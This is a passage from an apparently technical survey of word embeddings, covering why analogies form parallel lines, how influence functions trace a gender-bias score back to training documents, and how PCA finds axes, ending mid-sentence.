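Finding two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce a table is called matrix factorization. The vectors can reproduce the PMI table exactly only if they are long enough for every dot product to vary independently, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of about 36 billion cells, while two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain only about 380 million numbers. Word2vec therefore only approximates the table, and its objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones.

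GloVe fits the logarithm of each pair's co-occurrence count with the dot product of the two word vectors plus an offset for each word. According to *Why So Down?* (2019), Shazeer and colleagues noticed that the learned offsets closely follow the logarithms of the words' own counts. Subtracting those logarithms from the logarithm of the pair's count leaves the PMI, up to a constant, so GloVe factorizes much the same PMI table, except that it ignores pairs that never occur.

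Word2vec only roughly factorizes the PMI table. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec got 68.0% of Google's analogies right, while the best least-squares fit to the PMI table got 8.4%. The fit did poorly because it used most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever co-occur, whose PMI is hugely negative. Setting all negative values to zero raised the fit's score to 50.6%.

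Karkada and colleagues did better by replacing log *r* with 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio inside the logarithm. The two are nearly equal when *r* is close to 1 (0.69 and 0.67 at *r* = 2), but the replacement never falls below −2. Vectors fitted to the resulting table scored 66.3% and closely resemble word2vec's. Most of the theory still uses PMI because logarithms simplify the algebra.

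### The ratio condition

Pennington and colleagues, who designed GloVe around ratios like those for "ice" and "steam", also conjectured when an analogy should work. For "king is to queen as man is to woman", the condition is that

*p*(*x*|king) / *p*(*x*|queen) ≈ *p*(*x*|man) / *p*(*x*|woman)

for every word *x* in the vocabulary, where *p*(*x*|king) is the probability of finding *x* near "king". "Beard" should be more common near "king" than near "queen", and more common near "man" than near "woman" by about the same factor. For "throne", both ratios should be close to 1. "Bee" is likely to be an exception, since it often occurs near "queen" but has no special connection with "woman".

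Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The logarithm of the left-hand ratio is PMI(*x*, king) − PMI(*x*, queen), because *p*(*x*) cancels. This equals *c*·(king − queen), where *c* is the neighbour vector of *x*, and log *k* cancels too. If the two ratios are equal, then

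*c*·[(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0

for every neighbour vector *c*. Provided the neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so king − queen must equal man − woman. The argument also works in reverse, so exactly parallel differences imply equal ratios.

In real text the ratios are only roughly equal, and real vectors don't reproduce the table exactly. The proof doesn't show how many dimensions an analogy needs or why a language should satisfy the condition.

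### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions with a simplified model of a vocabulary. The model treats each word as a list of *d* attributes, each +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal, female or male, plural or singular. Each attribute makes two words more or less likely to co-occur, by a factor that doesn't depend on their other attributes. The ratio *p*(*i*, *j*)/(*p*(*i*)*p*(*j*)) for words *i* and *j* is the product of these *d* factors.

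If the two values of an attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + *s* for words that share a value and 1 − *s* for words that don't, where *s* is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. If *a* and *b* are the two words' values, the term is

½ ln(1 − *s*²) + γ*ab*, where γ = ½ ln((1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*)).

The first part is the same for all pairs of words. The second parts add up to γ₁a₁b₁ + … + γ_d a_d b_d, which is the dot product of two vectors with entries ±√γ₁, …, ±√γ_d. A word's vector is therefore its list of attributes, with each entry scaled by how strongly that attribute affects which words it appears with. The directions are straight because switching one attribute moves any word by the same amount along the same axis, whatever its other attributes are.

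The best short vectors for a symmetric table come from its leading eigenvectors, each of which gives every word one coordinate. In this model, one eigenvector has the same value for all words, and the others are the attributes. The gender eigenvector is positive for female words and negative for male ones. Its eigenvalue is γ times the number of words, so stronger attributes come first. If an attribute's two values are not equally common, the eigenvectors can mix attributes, but the analogies still hold exactly.

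### Four words and two attributes

For the smallest vocabulary that allows an analogy, with royalty at strength *s* = 0.6 and gender at *s* = 0.2, the coordinates are ±√(½ ln(1.6/0.4)) = ±0.83 for royalty and ±√(½ ln(1.2/0.8)) = ±0.45 for gender.

| Word | Royal, female | Vector | Co-occurrence with "king", relative to chance | PMI with "king" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1, −1 | (0.83, −0.45) | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 | 0.65 |
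| queen | +1, +1 | (0.83, 0.45) | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 0.25 |
| man | −1, −1 | (−0.83, −0.45) | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 | −0.73 |
| woman | −1, +1 | (−0.83, 0.45) | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | −1.14 |

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for "queen". The ratio condition also holds. With *x* = king, 1.92/1.28 and 0.48/0.32 both equal 1.5.

Each dot product is 0.24 higher than the pair's PMI. For king and queen, the dot product is 0.49 and the PMI is 0.25. This gap is the constant part of the sum. A third coordinate, identical for all four words, could close it only if its square were −0.24, and no real number has a negative square. Word2vec has two sets of vectors, so it could close the gap with a third coordinate of 0.49 in every word vector and −0.49 in every neighbour vector. In either case, the constant cancels when we subtract one word's vector from another's.

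The example also shows why the number of dimensions matters. If the vectors had only one coordinate, it would be royalty, the stronger attribute. "King" and "queen" would then have the same vector and be indistinguishable in vector arithmetic.

The straight directions also depend on the logarithm. If we factorize the raw ratios instead, the table has another eigenvector, for the product of royalty and gender. The coordinates are then ±√0.6 for royalty, ±√0.2 for gender and ±√0.12 for the product, plus a constant. On the product coordinate, "king" and "woman" are at −0.35 and "man" and "queen" are at +0.35, so king − man + woman is at −1.04. This point is 1.39 from "queen" and 1.13 from "king", so the answer is "king".

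### What happens on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia co-occurrences and tested them on the 19,544 questions in Google's analogy set. The set has flaws, but it allows a fair comparison between vectors tested on the same questions. As they kept more eigenvectors, accuracy rose at rates that varied by analogy category, then levelled off. Logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios gave higher accuracy than the raw ratios, as the model predicts. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking logarithms so that pairs that never co-occur would not have infinitely negative values.

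The model's vocabulary contains every possible combination of attributes, which no language does. In a simulation with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues kept only a random 15% of the words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well as long as the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

In real text from Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the first few eigenvectors represent broad topics. The words nearest the first include "jones", "scott" and "gary", which probably come from biographies, and those nearest the second include "government" and "council". The difference between the two words of an analogy pair is spread over several leading eigenvectors, so no single one represents the attribute that distinguishes the words.

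They also compared such differences within categories of around 30 pairs, for example "went" − "going" and its equivalents for other verbs. The table of dot products between the differences had one large eigenvalue and a spread of smaller ones that closely matched random noise. If the differences were identical, only one eigenvalue would be nonzero. Each difference seems to combine a shared direction with its own noise, which helps explain why averaging over many pairs gives a better direction than using one. As the number of dimensions grew, the shared direction first became clearer, then noise increasingly obscured it. Analogy scores don't always show this decline, because words also move further apart in larger spaces, leaving fewer wrong answers near the target.

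### Deleting the pairs

The gender direction does not seem to come from sentences that mention a king and a queen, or a man and a woman, together. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed from the corpus the sentences that contained both words of a pair, and the analogies survived. Korchinski and colleagues similarly took their Wikipedia table and, for each category of analogy, set the co-occurrences of the matching pairs to zero. Accuracy hardly fell, though with very many dimensions the deletions add noise that eventually harms the analogies.

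In the model, eight attributes give 256 words, and each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting these pairs changes 256 of the table's 65,536 cells, or 0.4%. The other cells still include the co-occurrences of "king" with words like "he", "father" and "beard", which identify it as a male word. The missing pairs matter less as the vocabulary grows, because for *N* words the deletion can shift the eigenvalues by an amount of order √*N* at most, while the eigenvalues of the attributes are proportional to *N*.

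Short vectors help because they can only fit the broad pattern, so they partly fill in the deleted cells. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the deletions too.

The same thing happens with attributes that are not binary. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the names of the months, which form a circle in many embedding spaces. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words. In 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a verb), and their dot products came close to the deleted values. The information came from seasonal words such as "ski", which is more common near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which has the opposite pattern.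 A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

So the evidence for a direction is spread over many contexts, most of which don't mention the opposites that define it. Anyone looking for the text behind a gender direction has to search well beyond the passages where male and female words appear together. Any one passage is unlikely to be essential for a common word, but a rare word depends more on each passage because a few supply its entire row of the co-occurrence table.

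### Earlier explanations

Arora and colleagues gave one of the first rigorous explanations in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). They model a text's topic as a vector that drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of a word *w* at any point is proportional to exp(*w*·*topic*), so words with similar vectors tend to appear in the same places. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by the number of dimensions.

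Korchinski and colleagues object to the even spread because it would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table all equal, whereas the real ones vary widely. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements by Mimno and Thompson (2017) showing that skip-gram vectors are not evenly spread. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out another problem, with using one set of vectors for both words and neighbours. The dot products of a single set of vectors can't produce a table with negative eigenvalues, but the PMI tables of typical corpora have them. The four-word example also has a negative eigenvalue, because of its negative constant.

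Besides proving the ratio condition, Ethayarajh and colleagues derived a test that involves only the words in the analogy. They define a shifted PMI, PMI(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*x*, *y*), and show that it determines the distance between the vectors of *x* and *y* under assumptions that include exact factorization and every word appearing near itself at the same rate. Since the vector differences in an exact analogy have equal length, all its pairs must have the same shifted PMI. This condition is not sufficient, because differences of equal length can point in different directions. On Wikipedia, the correlation between shifted PMI and squared distance was only moderate, about −0.5. However, across 14 categories of analogy, accuracy was lower where the shifted PMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70.

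Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that analogies between countries and capitals worked 95.4% of the time for well-known countries, whose names co-occurred with their capitals a median of 3,436.5 times. Analogies between countries and currencies, with a median of 19 co-occurrences, worked 9.2% of the time. They conclude that rare pairs give noisy estimates. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion experiments, in which analogies still worked when the paired words never co-occurred. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact factorization, but the pair's frequency is probably a proxy for another cause. Currency names may be rarer words, with noisier rows in the table, and several countries share names such as "peso" and "dinar".

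Allen and Hospedales start from the idea of a paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around both. If "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "queen" and "man" together, then

queen = king − man + woman + error.

Part of the error measures how far the paraphrase is from perfect. The rest depends on whether the words within each set occur together more or less often than chance would predict. This part largely cancels if the departure from chance is similar in both sets. The log *k* from negative sampling cancels completely, since there are two words on each side. On a small corpus, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for the other candidates plotted.

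This account requires fewer assumptions about how word vectors are distributed and includes an exact description of what can go wrong. But its central formula holds for any four words, with an error that varies in size, so the formula is informative only when the error is small. Measuring the error requires counts of the words that appear near "king" and "woman" when both are in the same window, and such data are scarce even in a large corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales provide no systematic evidence that the relationship holds in practice.

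All three accounts mainly explain how a pattern in the counts becomes a pattern in the vectors. The details of the training method seem to matter little. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that in any model that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes others apart, parallel lines result mainly from the co-occurrence statistics. Korchinski and colleagues also propose a reason for the pattern in the counts, and use it to predict which analogies appear first as dimensions are added and the effects of deletion.

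### What the independence assumption leaves out

The proposed explanation assumes that each attribute independently affects which words appear near a given word. The ratio condition then holds exactly, so the regularity is built into the model. The Wikipedia results support this assumption indirectly, but other models could probably produce the same results. For example, the model of months and seasons also predicts that the geometry remains after deletion.

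Independence rules out interactions, in which one attribute changes the effect of another. Gender may well affect which words appear near royal words differently from which appear near ordinary ones, if texts about kings focus on wars and texts about queens on marriages. The logarithms would then contain a product term like the one that broke the analogy for raw ratios, and king − queen would no longer be parallel to man − woman.

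In the attribute model, the directions for different attributes are also perpendicular, at least when each attribute's two values are equally common. Kozlowski and colleagues found that scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel overlap in the Gemma models. This is consistent with the attribute model if the opposites differ in more than one attribute, so that "soft" is also a kinder word than "hard", but the attribute model doesn't show whether that explanation is right.

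Many attributes don't apply to most words. "Carburettor" is neither royal nor common, and in English it has no gender. Korchinski and colleagues extended the model by allowing an attribute to take a neutral value of 0. This adds a weak eigenvector that separates neutral words from the rest, but changes the main directions only slightly.

Words with several meanings, such as "bank", are harder to handle, because no single list of attributes describes them. Ethayarajh and colleagues give "open is to closed as high is to low" as an analogy that makes sense to people but is unlikely to work, since all four words have many meanings.

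Attributes can also form hierarchies, where one attribute applies only to words that have another, as breeds apply only to dogs. Neither the attribute model nor the 2026 work on months explains the geometry other researchers have found for these categories. A straight direction can be the wrong shape for attributes that vary continuously. The PMI between two months depends on how far apart they are in the year, counting December as next to January, so the leading eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine of the date. A line from winter to summer would give April and October nearly the same projection.

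## Tracing a word-vector direction to the documents behind it

Even if the evidence for a gender direction is spread over thousands of contexts, some documents must matter more than others. Measuring each document's effect directly means deleting it and training the vectors again, which would take a million training runs for a million documents. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) found a way to estimate the effect of every such deletion without retraining, then retrained enough times to check the estimates. Their work is the most complete tracing of this kind.

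### A score for the gender direction

Brunet and colleagues traced a score called the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of implicit attitudes. It needs four lists of words. In the main example, *S* has eight science words, such as "physics", "nasa" and "astronomy", and *T* has eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "symphony". *A* has eight male words and *B* eight female ones. The association of a word *c* with maleness is

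*g*(*c*) = mean of cos(*c*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*c*, *b*) over *B*,

and the score is

WEAT = (mean of *g* over *S* − mean of *g* over *T*) / standard deviation of *g* over *S* and *T* together.

If all the vectors have length 1, *g*(*c*) is the dot product of *c* with a gender direction, which is the average male vector minus the average female vector. WEAT therefore measures how well the science words separate from the arts words along that direction.

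Suppose two science words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have associations of −0.08 and 0. The means differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.078, so the score is 1.53. Halving all four associations would halve both the difference in means and the standard deviation, so the score would not change. A high score means that the two lists' associations hardly overlap, but they may be close together. With eight words in each list, the score cannot exceed 1.94.

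### Subtracting a document

Brunet and colleagues used GloVe, which learns its vectors by minimising

*J* = Σ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ)(*w*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words. *X*ᵢⱼ is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*, with closer neighbours counting more. *w*ᵢ is the vector of word *i*, *u*ⱼ is the vector of word *j* in its role as a neighbour, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the offsets. The weight *f*(*x*) is (*x*/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for larger ones, so rare pairs matter less.

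The corpus affects the vectors only through the table *X*, which is the sum of one small table per document, so deleting document *k* means subtracting its table, *X*⁽ᵏ⁾, from *X*. This subtraction is exact, but predicting how the trained vectors would change is hard.

### The influence function

Statisticians have had a tool for such predictions since about 1980, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to machine learning. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise *R*(θ), the average of a loss *L*(*z*, θ) over *n* training points, and suppose that one point *z* changes to *z*′. If we move a small weight ε from the old point to the new one, the slope of the total loss at the new minimum must still be zero:

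∇*R*(θ) + ε[∇*L*(*z*′, θ) − ∇*L*(*z*, θ)] = 0.

Here ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one per parameter. At θ* the first term is zero, and close to θ* it is approximately *H*(θ − θ*), where *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slopes change. Evaluating the bracket at θ* and setting ε = 1/*n*, which replaces the old point completely, we get

θ − θ* ≈ −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹[∇*L*(*z*′, θ*) − ∇*L*(*z*, θ*)].

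The bracketed term is the push from the changed point, and *H* measures how strongly the data limit movement in each direction. The formula is exact for an ordinary average, which minimises squared distances. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, and changing the 6 to a 2 moves it by −4/4, to 2.

The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, but GloVe's loss doesn't have that shape because it multiplies two sets of unknowns together. GloVe also has about 86 million parameters when trained on the New York Times corpus, so *H* would be too large, with 86 million rows and as many columns. Koh and Liang's method avoids writing out *H*, but Brunet and colleagues found that it would still be too slow for scoring every document.

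One simplification deals with both difficulties. Brunet and colleagues train GloVe as usual, but for the estimate they hold the neighbour vectors *u* and the offsets *b* and *c* at their trained values and let only the word vectors *w* move. Each row of the table then affects a single word vector, and the loss is bowl-shaped in that vector. The giant Hessian splits into one small block per word, with 200 rows and columns for 200-dimensional vectors. After cancelling constants, the new vector of word *i* is

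*w*ᵢ′ ≈ *w*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ⁻¹(*G*ᵢ′ − *G*ᵢ), where *H*ᵢ = Σⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) *u*ⱼ*u*ⱼᵀ

and *G*ᵢ = Σⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ)(*w*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)*u*ⱼ. *G*ᵢ′ is the same sum with the counts that remain after the deletion.

For each document, the program subtracts the document's counts, updates the vectors of any of the 32 test words that occur in it, and recomputes the score. The old score minus the new one is the document's estimated effect, which is positive if the document raises the score.

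As a one-dimensional example of the formula, suppose that "astronomy" has only two neighbours, "she" at *u* = 1 and "he" at *u* = −1. It occurs near "he" 120 times and near "she" at least 100 times, so both weights are 1. Deleting an article with 20 of the "he" co-occurrences lowers the logarithm of that count by log(120/100) = 0.18. Since *H* is 2, "astronomy" moves 0.09 towards "she". If "astronomy" had occurred near "he" 1,200 times, deleting the same article would have moved it by only 0.008.

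### Checking the estimates

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, with 75-dimensional vectors, and on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, with 200-dimensional vectors. Besides the science–arts test, they used a harmless one that measures whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are. The science–arts score was 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the Times.

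For each test and corpus, they ranked the articles by estimated effect and removed the most influential ones in either direction, 10 to 1,000 from Wikipedia and 100 to 10,000 from the Times. They then trained five new sets of vectors on the remaining articles. The squared correlation between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.985 for all four combinations of test and corpus. Of the 40 targeted removals, 38 changed the score significantly. Only 2 of the 36 random removals did, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. Accuracy on analogies didn't noticeably change.

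The correlations somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because each is based on ten groups of articles chosen for their extreme predicted effects, and the larger groups contain the smaller ones. When removing a group reversed the sign of the score, the method underestimated the size of the change. Still, it ranked the groups correctly, which is mainly what someone looking for influential articles needs.

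A less computationally demanding method would be to calculate WEAT directly from a table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero, and find the articles whose removal changes that score most. Brunet and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia. The results table gives the change in the science–arts score after they removed the selected articles and retrained GloVe. A change below −100% means the score changed sign.

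| Articles removed | Chosen from PMI table | Chosen by influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

The influence estimate has an advantage here, since it predicts changes in the same GloVe vectors used to compute the final score. But removing the 10,000 Times articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the score of word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Brunet and colleagues also projected the science and arts words onto a gender axis built from the male and female words, and these projections moved in the expected directions too.

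In the Times, removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, was enough to reverse the science–arts score. This doesn't show that these articles contain all of the newspaper's gender bias, because an article's estimate measures how sensitive the score is to that article, given all the others. Brunet and colleagues describe their estimates as a decomposition of the total bias, but the estimates are not shares that add up to 1.14. If we reduced each article's contribution to the co-occurrence counts by 1%, every count would fall by the same factor, GloVe's offsets would absorb nearly all of the change, and the score would stay about the same. The true effects of small changes to all the articles must therefore roughly cancel out.

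### What the influential articles were about

Brunet and colleagues list the 50 Times articles with the largest estimated effects on the science–arts score, and most of them make sense. The articles that lowered the score include interviews with female doctors and scientists, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", which is about gaps in pay and recognition. Four of the headlines are about estrogen or hormone therapy, probably because such articles use words for women in reports of medical research. The articles that raised the score include obituaries of male astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list almost entirely of men.

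Some of the most influential articles contained male or female words from the test but none of its science or arts words, only words related to them. An article that places "hers" near "telescope" can change the score because "telescope" is a frequent neighbour of "astronomy". A search for passages where "she" occurs near "physics" would miss such articles. This fits the deletion experiments on analogies, in which removing every sentence that mentioned both words of a pair did not eliminate the direction.

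A few articles seemed to change the score in the opposite direction from what their text suggests. "The Guide", a list of events on Long Island, mentions an astronomy evening hosted by a group for women in science, yet it raised the score. Two or three others seemed unrelated to the subject. GloVe counts every pair of words within eight words of each other, so "his" near "astronomy" in one entry of an events listing can outweigh another entry about women in science. Brunet and colleagues don't report a blind test in which readers guess an article's effect from its text, so it is hard to know how much of the good fit between the articles' text and their effects is hindsight.

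### Rare words

Many of the 50 articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and WEAT gives "hers" the same weight as "she". Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far the word moved, relative to the other test words, when they removed influential articles. A few well-chosen documents can therefore change the score by moving one or two rare words. The reversal by 0.07% of the articles reflects both the content of the Times and a weakness of WEAT. Someone could exploit that weakness to make a corpus look less biased.

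Frequency distorts these scores in other ways. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that scores based on skip-gram and GloVe tend to show a male bias for frequent words. This dependence on frequency remains even after the words of the corpus are randomly shuffled, which destroys any real association. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) reports that word vectors also tend to group frequent words with positive ones and rare words with negative ones. It concludes that the anti-Black bias WEAT detected in its data came entirely from how often names occurred.

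Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, attach a margin of error to each GloVe vector. Like Brunet and colleagues, they hold the neighbour vectors and offsets fixed, which makes each word vector the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. The vector's covariance matrix is then σᵢ²*H*ᵢ⁻¹, where σᵢ² measures how badly the vector fits the word's counts. *H*ᵢ is the same matrix that determines how far a word moves when a document is removed, so the words that move most easily also tend to have the least certain positions.

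These margins can change conclusions. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the WEAT score for men with careers and women with family was higher than the scores for men with maths or science and women with the arts, but only the difference from maths was significant (*p* = 0.11 for science). Vallebueno and colleagues also measured how closely Asian surnames were associated with words for outsiders, and found that using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the result. Their method works only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In the Times corpus, 36% of words meet this condition at 300 dimensions and 96% at 50.

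### Retraining gives different vectors each time

Brunet and colleagues removed articles in groups because the effect of removing just one would have been too small to detect. GloVe starts from random numbers, so even cosine similarities differ between runs on the same text. For the Times, the science–arts score had a standard deviation of 0.124 between runs. The largest estimated effect of a single article was about 0.5% of the score, or 0.006, if the list of articles uses the same units as the paper's histogram. For that effect to reach twice its standard error, one would need roughly 3,500 runs with the article and as many without it. The estimates for single articles are therefore untested, and their accuracy is extrapolated from the groups.

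Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured this instability on six small corpora, including court opinions and Reddit posts. They trained each of four kinds of vectors 50 times under three conditions: with the documents in a fixed order, with the order shuffled, and with a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the corpus contains but allows repeats. Bootstrap sampling, which leaves out about 37% of the documents on average, consistently gave the most variable similarities. GloVe varied little when the documents stayed the same, even if their order changed, because it counts how often words occur together across the whole corpus before training begins.

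Antoniak and Mimno looked up the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in skip-gram vectors trained on seven bootstrap samples of one federal appeals court's opinions. No word appeared in all seven lists. One list began with "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion", while another included "incarceration" and "visit". Someone who had trained a single model might have concluded that the judges associated pregnancy with abortion law, or with prisons. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples, especially for small corpora. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures stability as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two vector spaces share.

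The bootstrap measures how much a word's vector moves when the documents are resampled, while the margins of Vallebueno and colleagues measure how well the vector fits the word's counts. A word that is common in only a few documents can fit its counts well and still move a great deal when a sample leaves those documents out, and the vector of a rare word used the same way across many documents may fit poorly but barely move. The bootstrap or an influence estimate is therefore the relevant test for finding the documents behind a result.

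### Extending the method to word2vec

Word2vec doesn't start from a finished table of counts, so the GloVe shortcut doesn't apply. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, first posted in 2020, return to the general formula. If *B* is any differentiable score, giving slightly more weight to a training example *z* changes it at the rate

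−∇*B*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

*L* is the training loss, here skip-gram's, and *B* can be WEAT or the distance a word's vector has moved since training began.

They applied this to about 2,000 plot summaries of science fiction shows. The vector for "Dooku", a Star Wars villain, was near words like "confrontation" and "fighters". Sentences about his alliance with the Sith moved it toward those words, and sentences about his youth as a Jedi moved it away. In a larger set of sentences from Wikipedia, they looked for the source of an association between African-American names and unpleasant words. Two of the most influential sentences defined Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, and neither contained any of the names. As in the Times, the association arose through words that were not in the test. The African-American names were closer than the European-American ones to words about religion, with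 an average cosine of 0.12 against 0.06.

The evidence is weaker than for GloVe. Silva and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining only on artificial data made up of points in three clusters. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for every point in one cluster, but for only 52% and 44% of the points in the other two. For word vectors, they continued training, reversing the updates for sentences that raised the score and applying normal updates for those that lowered it. This reduced one racial-bias score from 0.53 to 0.02, which shows that training on the selected sentences can change the score, but not that the original score came from them.

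### Reweighting documents, or just counting

Deleting documents to reduce a bias wastes text. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, keeps every document but multiplies its counts by its estimated effect on the bias score and subtracts the result from the total counts. This gives less weight to documents that raise the score and more to those that lower it. On the Simple English Wikipedia, the science–arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments–weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964, with no loss of accuracy on analogies. The reductions are modest, and each new set of test words requires a new calculation.

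McGovern's starting scores are also puzzling because they differ from those of Brunet and colleagues, who got 0.957 and 0.108 with the same corpus and settings. McGovern's second score differs from theirs by more than four of the standard deviations they measured between runs, so random starting points are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. McGovern doesn't discuss it.

For some questions, counting co-occurrences directly may be better than using vectors. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) defines a word's gender bias as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of occurring near female words and its probability of occurring near male ones. For "nurse" on Wikipedia, the ratio was 3.7. Across occupations, this measure correlated at 0.69 with the real share of women, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and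 GloVe. Standard formulas give a confidence interval, and tracing is easy because every co-occurrence is in a sentence one can look up. However, direct counts miss connections through related words, like those in the astronomy articles, and give poor estimates for rare words.

*A La Carte Embedding* (2018) averages the vectors of the words around every occurrence of a word, then learns a single matrix that maps these averages to the words' trained vectors. The average cosine similarity between the mapped and trained vectors can reach 0.9 or more. Each average splits exactly into one part per document, so the reconstructed vector's projection onto a fixed direction would also split this way. These parts would explain the reconstructed vector, but they could not show how the direction itself depends on the corpus.

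All of these methods need the training text, which rules out some of the most widely used vectors. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) acknowledge that the original 2014 GloVe vectors were released without careful documentation of the data versions or preprocessing. They document both for their replacement vectors, along with the random seeds. One of the new training sets contains two copies of a newswire archive, so anyone tracing those vectors to a story in that archive has to subtract the story's counts twice.

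## Finding axes without choosing the concepts first

All the directions so far began with a chosen concept, such as size or gender. An analyst can instead have a program compute axes from the vectors alone, then list the words at the ends of each axis and try to name it. This can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce meaningless axes, so the names need more checking.

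### The axes of greatest variance

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired words, but PCA also works on a whole vocabulary. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the previous ones, until there are as many axes as the space has dimensions. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

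The axis of greatest variance may not be meaningful. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, replaced each word of a book with its GloVe vector and ran PCA on the vectors. They looked closely at three novels and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Without filtering, the first component mainly separated very frequent words like "the" and "of" from rarer ones, so they removed the 100 most frequent words of each book. A similar contrast still appeared, as the results for *War and Peace* show.

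| Component | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| First | gerasim, maidservant, irritably, nikolaevich | any, government, than, its |
| Second | regiment, infantry, cavalry, battalion | really, yourself, feel, myself |
| Third | walked, sat, feet, screaming | principles, undertake, utmost, renounce |

The first component explains 7.0% of the variance and the second 4.2%. The first component also separates names such as "jaggers" and "dedalus" from common words like "government" in *Great Expectations* and *Ulysses*, and technical terms like "sessile" and "ovules" from pronouns in Darwin's book. Degli Esposti and Montemurro attribute this to GloVe, which places rare names and archaic words at the edge of the space. Someone who read only one end of the list for *War and Peace* might have mistakenly concluded that the axis represented Russian households.

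The second component looks much better because it separates military from personal vocabulary. However, its personal end was nearly the same in all three novels, so that end probably reflects GloVe more than Tolstoy. PCA also ignores word order, so shuffling the whole book would leave every component unchanged. It is worth checking how strongly the projections correlate with the logarithm of word frequency before naming a leading component.

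### Why ICA can single out one rotation

PCA relies entirely on means, variances and covariances, which tell it nothing once whitening has given every coordinate variance 1 and removed the correlations. If *Z* is the table of whitened vectors, with one row for each of *n* words, then *Z*ᵀ*Z*/*n* = *I*. For any rotation *R*,

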